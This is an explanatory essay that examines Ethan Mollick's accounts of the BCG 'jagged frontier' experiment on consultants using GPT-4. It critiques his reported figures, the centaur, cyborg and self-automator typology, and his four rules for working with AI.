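# Ethan Mollick's account of the BCG "jagged frontier" experiment in One Useful Thing and Co-Intelligence

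## What did the BCG experiment find, and how did Mollick first report it?

The "jagged frontier" experiment was a randomised trial of how generative AI affects professional work. In 2023 the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) gave some of its consultants access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, and compared their work on realistic consulting exercises with that of colleagues without AI. Consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and earned higher grades on an exercise about launching a new shoe. They were wrong more often than the others on a business case that the researchers had designed to make GPT-4 err. The researchers called this pattern the jagged frontier, an uneven boundary between tasks where AI does well or helps and tasks where it fails or harms, even when the tasks look equally hard to people.

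Ethan Mollick, one of the study's nine authors, wrote about it for general readers. He teaches innovation and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing. According to Metacast, a podcast site, he started the newsletter in November 2022 and planned to cover a different management paper in every post, but changed his subject when ChatGPT came out. By March 2023, Fortune (2023) was reporting on his test of how much marketing work AI tools could do in half an hour.

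Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School designed the BCG experiment, oversaw it and led the analysis, according to the author contributions in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), the published article. Mollick contributed to the design, the framing and the "prompt training", the materials that taught some consultants how to use GPT-4. Three of the nine authors worked at BCG, which collected the data and passed it to the team, and Lakhani was advising the firm on AI strategy.

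The study has two main versions with nearly the same title. Mollick's readers first heard about the working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The peer-reviewed article appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). Some of the numbers changed between the two versions.

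### Two exercises, three groups

Of the 852 consultants who answered an enrolment survey, 758 finished the experiment, and these made up about 7% of BCG's individual-contributor consultants. They had reason to try, because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus and supervisors were told who was in the top 20%.

Each consultant did only one of two exercises. The researchers gave 385 people the inside-frontier task, the shoe exercise, after pretesting it to make sure GPT-4 could do it well. The other 373 got the outside-frontier task, the business case. Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI to provide a baseline score, and the researchers then split people at random into three groups. One group continued without AI, the second got GPT-4, and the third, the overview group, got GPT-4 plus short videos and documents on how to prompt it.

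Consultants had 90 minutes to answer the 18 questions in the shoe exercise. They had to come up with at least ten ideas for a shoe for an underserved market, pick one, name it, segment the market, write slogans, a memo and press copy, and outline a long magazine article about the process. The baseline was a similar exercise about a new drink, with five questions and 30 minutes to answer them.

The business case had one right answer. The chief executive of a fictional company, Kleding, wanted to know which of three brands (Man, Woman or Kids) to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants had an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words, using a spreadsheet of financial data and a file of interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete on its own, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. A person who read the interviews carefully would choose a different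 brand from the one GPT-4 tended to recommend from the same material.

### Results on the shoe exercise

Consultants without AI answered 82% of the 18 questions, those with GPT-4 answered 91%, and the overview group answered 93%. The average gain from AI was about ten percentage points, or a little under two extra questions per person. Relative to the 82% baseline, that is a 12.2% increase, which is the source of the much-repeated "12.2% more tasks".

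Nobody could leave the exercise early, so the researchers measured speed by timing how long people took to reach the last question. The group without AI took 5,023 seconds, or nearly 84 minutes. The overview group got there 22.5% sooner, and the group with GPT-4 alone got there 27.6% sooner. The headline figure of 25.1% is the average of the two.

Quality is harder to measure. Human graders scored every answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores for each consultant. The gain was about 40% in the working paper and about 32% in the published article, which also adds two rounds of grading by people with experience in footwear design.

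| Grading | Mean without AI | Gain with GPT-4 plus overview | Gain with GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper: two graders per answer, BCG staff or MBA students | 4.10 | 1.75 (42.5%) | 1.56 (38%) |
| Published article: three MBA students per answer | 4.37 | 1.48 (33.9%) | 1.31 (29.9%) |
| GPT-4 as grader, published article | 7.10 | 1.35 (19%) | 1.22 (17.1%) |
| Shoe design experts, all 18 questions | 4.50 | 1.75 (39%) | 1.61 (36%) |
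| Shoe design experts, single ideas from question 1 | 4.04 | 0.57 (14%) | 0.47 (11.7%) |

The gain fell from 40% to 32% because the new set of graders gave higher scores to people working without AI, whose mean rose from 4.10 to 4.37. Adding the gains to these means shows that the AI users' scores barely changed between the two versions, going from 5.85 to 5.86 for the overview group and from 5.66 to 5.68 for the group with GPT-4 alone.

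Percentage gains on a scale like this also depend on how generous the grader is. GPT-4 gave the unaided consultants 7.10, so the 1.35-point gain in its scores is 19%. From the human graders' lower starting point, the same gain would be 31%.

The regrading by design experts, who were design students with footwear experience, addresses the worry that business students might mistake fluent AI prose for good work. Over all 18 questions, the experts saw a larger gain in points than the MBA graders did. But when the researchers broke up the idea lists and had experts score each shoe idea separately, for creativity only, the gain shrank to between 12% and 14%. GPT-4 may have helped less with having ideas than with writing up a product plan, or the gain may have shrunk because the graders were asked a different question. Either way, the results show that GPT-4 improved the work, but no single percentage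 is a reliable measure of how much it raised "quality".

Consultants with GPT-4 also produced ideas that were more alike than those of consultants working unaided. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured this by turning each shoe idea into a vector that represents its meaning and comparing how close different consultants' vectors were. A hundred separate ChatGPT sessions with no human involved produced the most similar ideas.

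### Results on the business case

Without AI, 84.5% of consultants picked the right brand. With GPT-4 alone 70.6% did, and in the overview group 60%. The average loss is 19 percentage points. (In the abstract of the published article the authors write "19% less likely", which is a slip: relative to 84.5%, the drop is nearer 23%.)

So the consultants with training did worst. The difference between 70.6% and 60% is statistically weak, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.10 depending on the controls, which misses the usual 5% threshold. If the overview made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance in eight to ten of every hundred such experiments. The speed data point the same way and are statistically stronger. The overview group spent 30% less time on the case than consultants without AI, while those with GPT-4 alone spent 18% less, and the difference between the two groups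 is significant at the 5% level.

One possible reason comes from the shoe exercise, where the researchers measured retainment, the share of GPT-4's text that a consultant kept in the submitted answer, from 0 to 1. They counted the character edits between each answer and the closest GPT-4 response, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. The most common average was about 0.87, close to copying and pasting, and the overview group kept even more than the others. Higher retainment went with higher grades on this exercise. Dell'Acqua and colleagues could not tell whether training had taught people to get answers worth keeping or had made them trust the model more, which would be harmful on a case where the model's answer is wrong.

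The AI users' wrong answers also read well. Graders who did not know the right brand scored the notes for clarity and persuasiveness, and AI users scored higher by 1.05 points (GPT-4 alone) and 1.47 points (GPT-4 with the overview) on a mean of 5.86. The advantage held among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand. The working paper calls this measure "recommendation quality", but the published article calls it "subjective coherence quality", which is a better name because a wrong recommendation can still score well.

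These findings come from one case, which the authors acknowledge as a limitation, and they chose it because GPT-4 failed at it. The experiment therefore shows that capable people can lose accuracy by using AI on a task like this, but it doesn't estimate how often consultants face such tasks.

### Mollick's post of September 2023

Mollick announced the findings in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* on about 18 September 2023. He wrote that the working paper was "out today", and the published article gives 18 September as the working paper's release date. The post was up by 21 September, when Stride's *If you read only one thing about AI/LLMs this week* (2023) recommended it.

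Mollick began with the question of whether AI mattered for the future of work, and wrote that the new paper "strongly suggests the answer is YES". He then reported that consultants using AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The 40% figure was later lowered. After giving the results, he credited the rest of the team, said that he was condensing 58 pages into a post and that any mistakes were his own, and referred readers with questions about numbers or methods to the paper. He also warned that the paper had not been peer reviewed and might contain errors.

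He explained the frontier only after that, using an image that people have remembered longer than most of the numbers. He asked readers to picture a fortress wall, with some towers jutting out into the countryside and other stretches folding back towards the centre of the castle. The further a task is from the centre, the harder it is. AI can do everything inside the wall, and what lies outside is hard for it, but nobody can see the wall. For example, a sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words seem about equally difficult, yet GPT-4 wrote good sonnets and kept missing the 50 words, because a language model processes text in tokens (chunks that often do not match whole words) and has no direct access to the word count.

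Mollick then gave the shoe results and claimed that AI works as a "skill leveler". In the second half, he turned to the business case and told readers that the team had chosen it to exploit GPT-4's blind spots, so that the model would give a wrong but convincing answer. He reported that consultants got it right 84% of the time without AI and "60-70% of the time" with it. He attributed the drop to "falling asleep at the wheel", a phrase from an earlier study by Dell'Acqua for what happens when people stop paying attention because the AI is usually good. He then described two styles of use, the centaur and the cyborg, as the way to avoid this, and ended by discussing how fast the frontier was moving.

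Mollick's summary of a long paper for lay readers is mostly faithful. Its weak spot is "60-70%", which reads like a rough estimate or a range but combines the results of two groups, 70% for people who only had GPT-4 and 60% for people who had also received training. Mollick mentioned the training once, in the part about shoes, where he said that consultants did better with AI whether or not they had received it. A reader would conclude that a little instruction is at worst harmless. On the business case, however, the data suggest that training made people hastier and, less firmly, that it made them less accurate. This was arguably the paper's most useful result for readers who wanted to know how to use these tools, and it concerned training materials that Mollick had worked on.

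Mollick also got two smaller points at least partly wrong. He wrote that many consultants "did get both inside and outside the frontier tasks right", but none could have, since each consultant saw only one of the exercises. The most charitable reading is that he meant the two halves of the business case, since GPT-4 was good at one of them, writing a persuasive note. He also said that the human and AI graders "agreed with each other". They agreed on the direction of the effect but much less on its size, which was about 40% by the human grades in the working paper and 17% to 19% by GPT-4's.

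He also called the experiment pre-registered, meaning that the team had filed its plan in advance. The filed plan covered the groups, the outcomes and the main analyses. It did not include a detailed description of the tasks or, as the authors say in a note to the published article, the jagged frontier.

### Did AI level skills?

The "skill leveler" claim rests on two figures in the working paper. Dell'Acqua and colleagues split consultants into halves by their baseline score on the drink exercise. Among those who then got GPT-4, the bottom half scored 43% higher on the shoe exercise than they had on the drink exercise, and the top half scored 17% higher. Mollick reported the 43% but not the 17%, saying only that top consultants got "less" of a boost. He then wrote about technology that lifts all workers to the top tiers of performance, and about the steam shovel, which made digging skill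 irrelevant.

The comparison does not support so strong a claim. It measures people's scores with AI against their own earlier scores on a different exercise, and it uses those same earlier scores to divide them into top and bottom halves. A score on a 30-minute exercise depends partly on ability and partly on luck, such as happening to think of a good idea or getting a strict grader. The bottom half therefore includes a disproportionate number of people who were unlucky. On the next exercise their luck is average, so their scores tend to rise with or without AI, and the top half's scores tend to fall for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

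Luck can make AI appear to level a difference in skill where none exists, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose all consultants are equally able and deserve a 5. On the drink exercise, half are unlucky and get a 4, and half are lucky and get a 6. On the shoe exercise, luck evens out, so both halves would average 5 without AI. If GPT-4 adds 1.5 points to everyone's score, both halves average 6.5. The "bottom half" has then risen 63%, from 4 to 6.5, and the "top half" 8%, from 6 to 6.5.

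Real consultants do differ in ability, so the true distortion must be smaller than that, but the regressions suggest it is not trivial. In the published article, one extra point on the baseline predicts only about 0.17 points on the shoe exercise after controlling for who had AI, so the baseline is a poor guide to how people do an hour later. Part of that weak relationship may be genuine levelling, since most of the sample had GPT-4, which may have pulled their scores together.

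The control group could help to separate the two. Its members did both exercises without AI, so if their bottom half also jumped, that jump would measure the effect of luck. But the skill figure in the published article shows only AI users. The text no longer gives the 43% and 17% figures, although the authors still conclude that the lower half gained most and that AI may act as an equaliser among elite professionals. Weaker performers also gained more in studies of customer support agents and law students, but among small entrepreneurs in Kenya the stronger ones benefited and the weaker ones tended to do worse. Mollick was less cautious. A week after the post, he was describing AI as a skills leveller "for a huge range of professional work", in a passage that Willison, a software developer, quoted on his weblog on 25 September 2023.

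### Two meanings of "frontier"

Mollick's wall marks what AI can do by itself. The working paper's abstract uses the same idea, describing some tasks as easy for AI and others that look similar as beyond it. In the published article, a task lies inside the frontier if people do it better with AI's help and outside if they do it worse. The working paper already contained both ideas and switched between them, and in practice they often classify a task the same way.

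The two definitions classify Mollick's own example differently. GPT-4 could not reliably write a poem of exactly 50 words, so the task is outside Mollick's wall. But a person who asks GPT-4 for a draft and trims it to 50 words may still finish sooner, and with a better poem, than someone who starts from a blank page, so the task would be inside by the published article's definition.

The business case also had parts on both sides of the frontier. GPT-4 tended to choose the wrong brand, and consultants who used it made worse choices, so the two definitions agree on that part. But the same consultants wrote more persuasive notes within the same hour of work. This is close to what the authors mean when they say that a single workflow can straddle the frontier.

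Under the second definition, the frontier depends partly on the people using AI, which the image of a wall obscures. Their performance can vary with how much they check, what they have learned to expect, and whether someone has just shown them how good the tool can be. Both AI groups used the same version of GPT-4 on the same case, yet one lost 14 points of accuracy and the other lost 24.5. Mollick has mostly kept to the first definition. In a later interview with Sana Labs, where he shared credit for the term with his co-authors, he again described the frontier as what AI is unexpectedly good or bad at.

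## What are centaurs and cyborgs, and do they do better?

Mollick described two ways of working with AI that he thought would protect readers from errors like those on the business case. A centaur divides the work, giving some parts to AI and keeping others. A cyborg works with AI continuously within each part of a task.

"Centaur" and "cyborg" are both older than the experiment. In the working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that the chess champion Garry Kasparov prominently used "centaur" to describe how humans and AI might collaborate in chess. They credit "cyborg" to Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who proposed it in their 1960 article "Cyborgs and Space". They also narrowed "centaur" from its chess meaning, any partnership of person and machine, to partnerships with a clear division of labour.

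### Two patterns in the logs

BCG's platform recorded every prompt the consultants typed and every reply from GPT-4. In Appendix E of the working paper, the researchers used these logs to describe how the consultants worked on the business case.

Their example of a centaur is a consultant they call BA1, who worked out a recommendation without AI and then used GPT-4 to write it up. BA1 gave the model the facts to include and told it to draft a memo urging the chief executive to focus on the Kleding Man brand.

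The cyborg, BA3, started from text that GPT-4 had already produced. He asked for editorial changes and then told the model to "act as a consultant", which was his own job. Users call this assigning a persona. According to the researchers, it can help because a model has learned from a wide range of text, and a persona can steer it towards the relevant part.

Appendix E lists three centaur practices: asking AI for general information about the problem, asking it how a method works, and having it polish the user's own text. It lists eleven cyborg practices, including breaking the task into steps for the model, showing it examples of a correct answer, asking it to check its own work, pointing out contradictions, and telling it to reconsider when the user disagrees.

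Centaurs and cyborgs are sometimes hard to tell apart. Both BA1 and BA3 used GPT-4 to improve a piece of writing, but they differed in who had done the thinking behind it. The researchers also classified sub-tasks and allowed that one person might be a centaur for some kinds of work and a cyborg for others. So in 2023 the terms described habits that anyone might adopt or drop.

### Mollick's claim and its source

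In One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, Mollick wrote that many consultants got both kinds of task right, and that "the key seemed to be" following one of these two approaches. No consultant did both exercises, so the claim has to rest on the business case. "Many" is fair, since the group sizes and accuracy rates in the published article, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, imply that 159 of the 244 consultants (65%) who had GPT-4 for the case chose the right brand.

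"Key" is harder to support. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied the AI users who got the case right and found two main patterns, centaur and cyborg behaviour. This doesn't show that either pattern helped, because the 85 AI users who got the case wrong may have worked in the same ways just as often. The working paper gives no success rates by type. The researchers wrote in Appendix E that they were still investigating the effect on performance and that they "assume" some of the practices work better than others.

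Mollick's "seemed" was a reasonable hedge, and the paper's abstract was worded no more cautiously, presenting centaurs and cyborgs as two patterns of "successful AI use". But he ended the post with a stronger claim, that centaurs and cyborgs get "more varied, more correct, and better results" than humans or AI can alone.

The working paper doesn't establish any part of this. The researchers measured variety only on the shoe exercise, where they did not sort anyone into centaurs and cyborgs. AI users as a whole produced less varied ideas on that exercise than people without AI. On correctness, AI users as a whole also did worse than people without AI. The researchers ran ChatGPT sessions without a human but reported no grades for them, so the paper can't show whether centaurs or cyborgs beat AI alone. Mollick still kept the two types in his later writing, including One Useful Thing's *I, Cyborg*,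 where he called them approaches to "co-intelligence" and gave an example from his own data analysis.

### Copying and grades on the shoe exercise

In the working paper's shoe exercise, people who kept more of GPT-4's text got higher scores. This retainment analysis is the closest thing in the paper to a test of whether dividing or blending the work is what makes AI useful. If it were, people who added more of their own should have done better.

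Copying was probably even more common than the typical retainment of 0.87 suggests, because an answer that combines two of GPT-4's replies gets a low retainment value even if the consultant wrote none of it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues fitted a straight line to retainment and score, with a slope of 1.21 points on the ten-point scale. By that line, someone with a retainment of 0.87 would score about 0.45 points higher than someone with 0.5.

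The scores in this analysis look like GPT-4's, although the appendix does not name the grader. The fitted line starts at about 7.55 for a consultant who kept none of the AI's text, whereas human graders gave AI users an average below 6 and GPT-4 gave them about 8.5. If GPT-4 did the grading, part of the slope may come from it giving high marks to text like its own.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues could not tell whether the heavy copiers had deferred to the model or had refined its replies over several rounds before copying them. If they had deferred to it, the people who did best on the shoe exercise were those who added least, and working as a centaur or a cyborg would seem to be wasted effort on a task that GPT-4 does well. If they had refined its replies, they were good cyborgs whose work went into the conversation and could not be seen in the final text. Retainment could be high in either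 case, so the analysis neither confirms nor refutes Mollick's claim. It does show that consultants could submit text very close to GPT-4's and still earn high grades.

The working paper also applies this measure too broadly. In the discussion, the researchers write that professionals who did badly with AI "tended to blindly adopt its output", and they cite the retainment score as a measure of how common this was. But they calculated retainment only for the shoe exercise, where copying went with better grades. The paper gives no equivalent figure for the business case, where blind copying would have hurt performance.

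### A third type: the self-automator

The published article's abstract no longer mentions centaurs or cyborgs. In a note, the authors leave the typology to "separate qualitative work" by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, a paper called "Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators". *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises the version dated 8 December 2025. Randazzo is a doctoral candidate at Warwick Business School. His six co-authors, including Mollick, all worked on the original study.

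The follow-up looks more closely at the business case, without a new experiment. It covers 244 consultants, the same number who had GPT-4 for that case. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, the researchers had time-stamped logs and follow-up interviews. The logs contained nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model, about 20 per person.

This time the researchers gave each consultant a single type. Four of them explain the types in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) by asking who selects what needs to be done and who works out how to do it. Centaurs kept control of both. Cyborgs decided what to do but let GPT-4 strongly influence how they did it. Self-automators left both to the model. No consultant fit the fourth combination, in which the AI chooses the tasks and the human decides how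 to do them.

| | Centaur | Cyborg | Self-automator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants (rounded) | 14% | 60% | 27% |
| Chooses what to do | Human | Human | AI |
| Works out how to do it | Human | Largely AI | AI |
| Accuracy | Highest | Below centaurs | Below centaurs |
| Persuasiveness of the memo | About equal to cyborgs | About equal to centaurs | Lowest |
| Skills gained, according to the researchers | Subject knowledge | Using AI | None |

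One centaur asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then applied the formula in Excel. Self-automators typically pasted all the material into one or two prompts. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of them submitted GPT-4's answer unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that self-automation may be more common in ordinary offices, because these consultants were diligent and knew that researchers were studying them.

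Candelon and colleagues also warn companies against judging engagement by how much people edit AI's output. A cyborg who improves a text over many rounds and then accepts it can look the same in the data as a self-automator who accepts the first draft. The 2023 retainment analysis had the same ambiguity.

The new counts weaken Mollick's "key". Centaurs and cyborgs made up about 74% of the 244, or about 180 people, but only 159 AI users chose the right brand. Even if every self-automator chose the wrong one, about 20 centaurs and cyborgs must have too. Some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its work, as careful users are supposed to do, and its confident justification of the wrong answer convinced them.

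### How accurate was each type?

The three accounts of the follow-up rank the types without giving percentages, but the totals from the original experiment limit what those percentages can be. About 34 consultants were centaurs. If all of them were right, 125 of the other 210 were right, or 60%. If centaurs were only as accurate as AI users in general, 65% of the others were right. So between 60% and 65% of cyborgs and self-automators combined were right, compared with 84.5% of consultants without AI.

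Cyborgs could have matched the unaided consultants only if self-automators were right about one time in ten. That is possible, since self-automators mostly submitted what GPT-4 gave them and the researchers had designed the case to mislead GPT-4. But for cyborgs to be clearly "more correct" than humans alone, as Mollick put it, self-automators would have had to be wrong almost every time.

By the same arithmetic, the centaurs' rate could be anywhere from 65% to 100%. They may have done better than people without AI, or worse than them but still better than the other AI users. The group had only 34 people, so even a measured rate of 85% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

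### Skills

The researchers also report that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the subject ("upskilling"), cyborgs got better at working with AI ("newskilling"), and self-automators did neither. Accounts of the cyborgs' professional expertise differ slightly. Candelon and colleagues write that cyborgs maintained it, while Walsh reports that they gained little.

These findings deserve more caution than the accuracy ranking. AI users spent an average of 26 to 31 minutes on the business case, depending on their group, which is very little time to build or lose expertise. None of the three accounts describes testing skills before and after the task. Walsh's evidence for centaurs comes from the kinds of questions they asked the model and what they told interviewers. Someone who looks up a growth formula and applies it plausibly learns more than someone who pastes in a spreadsheet, but it would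 take months of observation to show that a style of use builds or undermines careers.

### Did the style cause the result?

The researchers assigned access to GPT-4 at random, but each consultant chose how to use it. That choice may have depended on things that also affect accuracy. In 2023 the researchers suggested that skill in the subject, practice with AI and attitudes towards it might all explain why people used it differently.

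Finding the right answer could even lead consultants to work like centaurs, rather than the other way around. BA1 had settled on a recommendation before asking GPT-4 for a memo. A consultant who already has the answer doesn't need to ask for one and will look like a centaur in the logs, while one who is stuck or short of time has good reason to paste in the whole case. In that situation, the centaur style doesn't make consultants more accurate.

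Ability mattered. In the published article, consultants who got the baseline case right were 11 or 12 percentage points more likely to get the main case right. Researchers could use the baseline result to compare centaurs with cyborgs of similar ability. That would remove some of the problem, but it wouldn't account for differences in effort or confidence. None of the accounts mentions such an adjustment.

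The choice of task also favours centaurs. GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand in this case, so consultants who did the analysis themselves avoided its main error. On a task where the model's analysis is better than theirs, doing it themselves would be a handicap. Candelon and colleagues recommend centaur behaviour for high-stakes decisions where accuracy matters most, which is sensible when people have reason to doubt the model. But this case does not show that centaurs are more accurate in general.

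The Harvard institute recommends the cyborg style for persuasion and generating ideas. But cyborgs and centaurs were about equally persuasive, and the follow-up did not cover the exercise in which consultants generated ideas.

Testing whether either style helps would require randomly assigning consultants to work as centaurs or cyborgs, then comparing both groups with people working alone. The closest the BCG experiment came was its prompting overview, the only instruction on using AI that the team assigned at random. Consultants who received it were faster on the business case and, if anything, less accurate.

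## What did Mollick advise users to do, and does the evidence support it?

Mollick's advice to work as a centaur or cyborg was part of a larger set of instructions. In chapter 3 of *Co-Intelligence* (April 2024), he sets out four rules: always invite AI to the table, be the human in the loop, treat AI like a person and tell it what kind of person it is, and assume that this is the worst AI you will ever use. He describes the BCG experiment in chapter 6, "AI as a Coworker".

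### The four rules

Mollick's first rule is that users should try AI on everything. The purpose is to learn what the tool can and can't do, according to *Learning to Live With AI* (2024), The Wall Street Journal's review of the book. The rule follows from the jagged frontier. Users can't see where AI's abilities end, so "you will need to experiment", as Mollick writes in a passage quoted on I'd Rather Be Writing, a blog about technical writing. In June 2024, in a remark Willison quoted on his weblog, Mollick said readers named this rule as the one with the biggest impact on them. That March he had said that users needed ten hours of practice, and that fewer than 5% of the people in the groups he spoke to had done that much. The ten-hour figure seems to be a rule of thumb from his own experience. The BCG study supports the premise that users can't easily tell which tasks AI can do, but the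 researchers did not test whether trying AI on everything helps them learn.

Mollick's second rule is that users should keep checking the AI's work and making the decisions themselves, because AI makes mistakes that need human judgement. *AI & Relationships*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog, also quotes him as writing that being in the loop "helps you maintain and sharpen your skills".

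This rule has the most research behind it, chiefly Dell'Acqua's earlier experiment, "Falling Asleep at the Wheel". Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge the applicants' mathematical ability. He gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm and varied the algorithm's accuracy. Recruiters with the better algorithm made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. Those with the better algorithm spent less time on the résumés and more often took the recommended candidate automatically, while those with the worse one learned to work with it and improved. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

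The result is good evidence that people pay less attention when a tool is usually right, but weaker evidence that Mollick's remedy of keeping a human in the loop works. The recruiters were already humans in the loop, as were the consultants who used GPT-4 and recommended the wrong Kleding brand. A person in the loop helps only if they keep paying attention, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters paid less attention when the AI was better. If that holds generally, Mollick's second rule, to be the human in the loop, will become harder to follow as AI improves, which he predicts in his fourth rule.

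The third rule amounts to giving the model a persona. The BCG researchers reported no results on this practice, so the rule is based mostly on Mollick's own trials. He also drew on research into prompts that treat a model as human. The Wall Street Journal's reviewer mentions a Google model that did best when the prompt told it to take a deep breath and work step by step.

That kind of evidence is now dated. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, an October 2026 post, Mollick wrote that newer models are better at planning the steps themselves, and that his own group's research found much less value in prompting them to do so. He has kept the looser idea of thinking of AI as a person. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, from June 2026, he wrote that AIs may not be people but often act enough like people for this to be a good mental model.

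The fourth rule is a forecast and draws little on the experiment, which used a single model. Users who follow it treat any weakness as temporary and keep retesting. The forecast has held up very well. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), Mollick counted 180 models better than GPT-4 was at its release, 19 of which can run on a smartphone. He also cited the evaluation group METR, which measured how long a task, in human working time, a model has at least a 50% chance of completing. By his account, that length rose from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, or eight doublings. But the rule describes the best model overall, and in the same post Mollick called AI "still quite a bad long-form writer". A user who knows that models are improving still doesn't know whether a particular task has moved inside the frontier.

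### The experiment in the book

Chapter 6 of Co-Intelligence appears to follow the 2023 newsletter post closely, according to a machine-made podcast about the book from Aibrary. In the podcast's summary, the book repeats both of the post's weak points: the merged "60 to 70%" figure for consultants with AI, and the claim that centaur and cyborg work helped them avoid the trap.

Mollick also tells readers to divide their jobs into tasks and decide how to handle each one. *Centaur and Cyborg Work*, an unsigned wiki page about the book, lists his five categories.

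| Category | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Just me | The person, because AI is no use or the work should stay human | Parenting, writing in a personal voice |
| Delegated | AI, with careful checking by the person | Expense reports, scheduling |
| Automated | AI, with no human review | Spam filtering |
| Centaur | Person and AI do separate parts | The person chooses the analysis and AI makes the charts |
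| Cyborg | Person and AI pass one task back and forth | The person drafts a paragraph and AI suggests alternatives |

A user already has to know what AI does well to fill in this table. In the One Useful Thing post *I, Cyborg*, Mollick describes the BCG centaurs as doing the work they were strongest at and handing tasks inside the frontier to AI. A consultant could have followed that description and still failed, because analysing a spreadsheet and some interviews looked like a task inside the frontier.

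Careful checking is meant to catch such mistakes, but Mollick warns that asking an AI to explain its answer is an unreliable way to check it. In a passage quoted in the reading notes *Co-Intelligence, Ethan Mollick*, he says the explanation will seem right but has nothing to do with how the AI reached the answer. The cyborgs who asked GPT-4 to check its work on the business case made the mistake of relying on this kind of check.

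### How Mollick used AI to write the book

*I, Cyborg* is about the writing of *Co-Intelligence*, and Mollick's example of cyborg work is a paragraph he couldn't finish. With earlier books, a paragraph like that could hold up his writing for hours. This time he asked AI to rewrite and complete it in ten versions across four professional styles, and got persuasive, informative, narrative and other versions. He rarely used any of the text, but it gave him ways to continue.

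Mollick's example of centaur work is reading research. He is not a computer scientist, so he asked AI to summarise technical papers and used the summaries to check his own understanding. He considered the AI better at summarising and himself better at understanding. The summaries also helped him find papers again among more than 200 references.

Mollick invented AI personas to criticise his early drafts. He created one, Ozymandias, by telling the AI to speak in a pompous, self-important voice, be very helpful and focus on simplifying things. Mollick thinks academics make everything too complicated, and he acted on the persona's advice about what to cut from a chapter. He kept his jokes despite its warning that the humour might seem forced.

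In the first and last of these examples, a bad suggestion did Mollick almost no harm. An experienced writer can quickly see that a paragraph is poor, and an opinion about a joke can't be wrong in the way that a choice of brand can. The paper summaries are closer to the business case, because a summary can read well and contain an error that a non-specialist would miss. For his next book, Mollick had several models check his facts, but he also read every paper he cited.

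These are one author's impressions, and there is no version of the book written without AI for comparison. The second time, Mollick acknowledged that he may have resolved some intellectual struggles too quickly and that AI may have subtly redirected his thinking.

### Does using AI reveal the frontier?

Mollick's central advice is to learn the frontier by using AI a lot. The best argument for this is that users have few other ways to learn where the frontier lies. In *15 times to use AI and 5 not to*, from December 2024, he wrote that no general manual describes its shape, and that people have to rely on trial and error and what their peers have learned. Any manual would also go out of date with the next model.

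To keep up, Mollick recommended in July 2024 that people and organisations keep an "impossibility list" of things AI can almost do but can't yet, and recheck it whenever a model is updated. His example was creating a satisfying puzzle or mystery. In January 2026, in *Management as AI superpower*, he described a complete 1980s-style adventure game that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had made from a single prompt asking for interesting and solvable puzzles. He called the result "genuinely amazing" but didn't rate the puzzles themselves.

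The BCG experiment provides the main contrary evidence. Choosing where a company should invest is ordinary work for consultants, yet they did it worse with GPT-4, and brief training did not prevent this. But they had at most an hour for the case, far short of the ten hours Mollick recommends, and nobody followed them through months of use. The result counts against the idea that a little experience and some instruction are enough, but leaves open whether much more experience would help.

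Much depends on whether users find out when they are wrong. Anyone can check the length of a 50-word poem by counting, but a mistaken recommendation in confident prose has no such obvious sign of error, and a user who accepts many of them may only become more trusting. Mollick described this problem in his September 2025 post *On Working with Wizards*. When GPS fails, he wrote, he soon reaches a dead end, but the better AI gets at analysing his research, the harder it becomes to know if it is wrong. The impossibility list also misses such errors, because it includes only tasks at which AI has visibly failed. The Kleding case would probably never have made the list, because GPT-4's answer looked fine. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern too, since the ones who improved with practice had the weaker algorithm, whose mistakes were presumably easier to notice.

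Practice should therefore teach more when the user can check the answer. Mollick often can in his own trials. For *On Working with Wizards*, he gave the paper that had launched his academic career to GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's most powerful model for paying users. In under ten minutes, the model found a small inconsistency between two tables that no reviewer had noticed. Mollick knew the paper well enough to confirm the error, but he couldn't tell how the model had found it.

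By September 2026 he had made expertise part of the advice. In *The Overhang* he listed four personal advantages for working with AI (deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste and agency) and called deep knowledge "the only way to truly understand" the frontier's shape, at least in one's own field. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the first rule, which seemed to offer anyone a way to learn by use. But the experiments suggest that experts will still miss errors if they don't look closely. The consultants had the skill to solve the case, and the experienced recruiters were the ones whose attention slipped.

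Mollick had already qualified "invite AI to everything" in the December 2024 post. He said his list drew more on experience than on science. He recommended AI for work that an expert can assess quickly, and advised against it when people need to learn something, when the effort is the point, when accuracy must be very high, or when they don't understand how AI fails.

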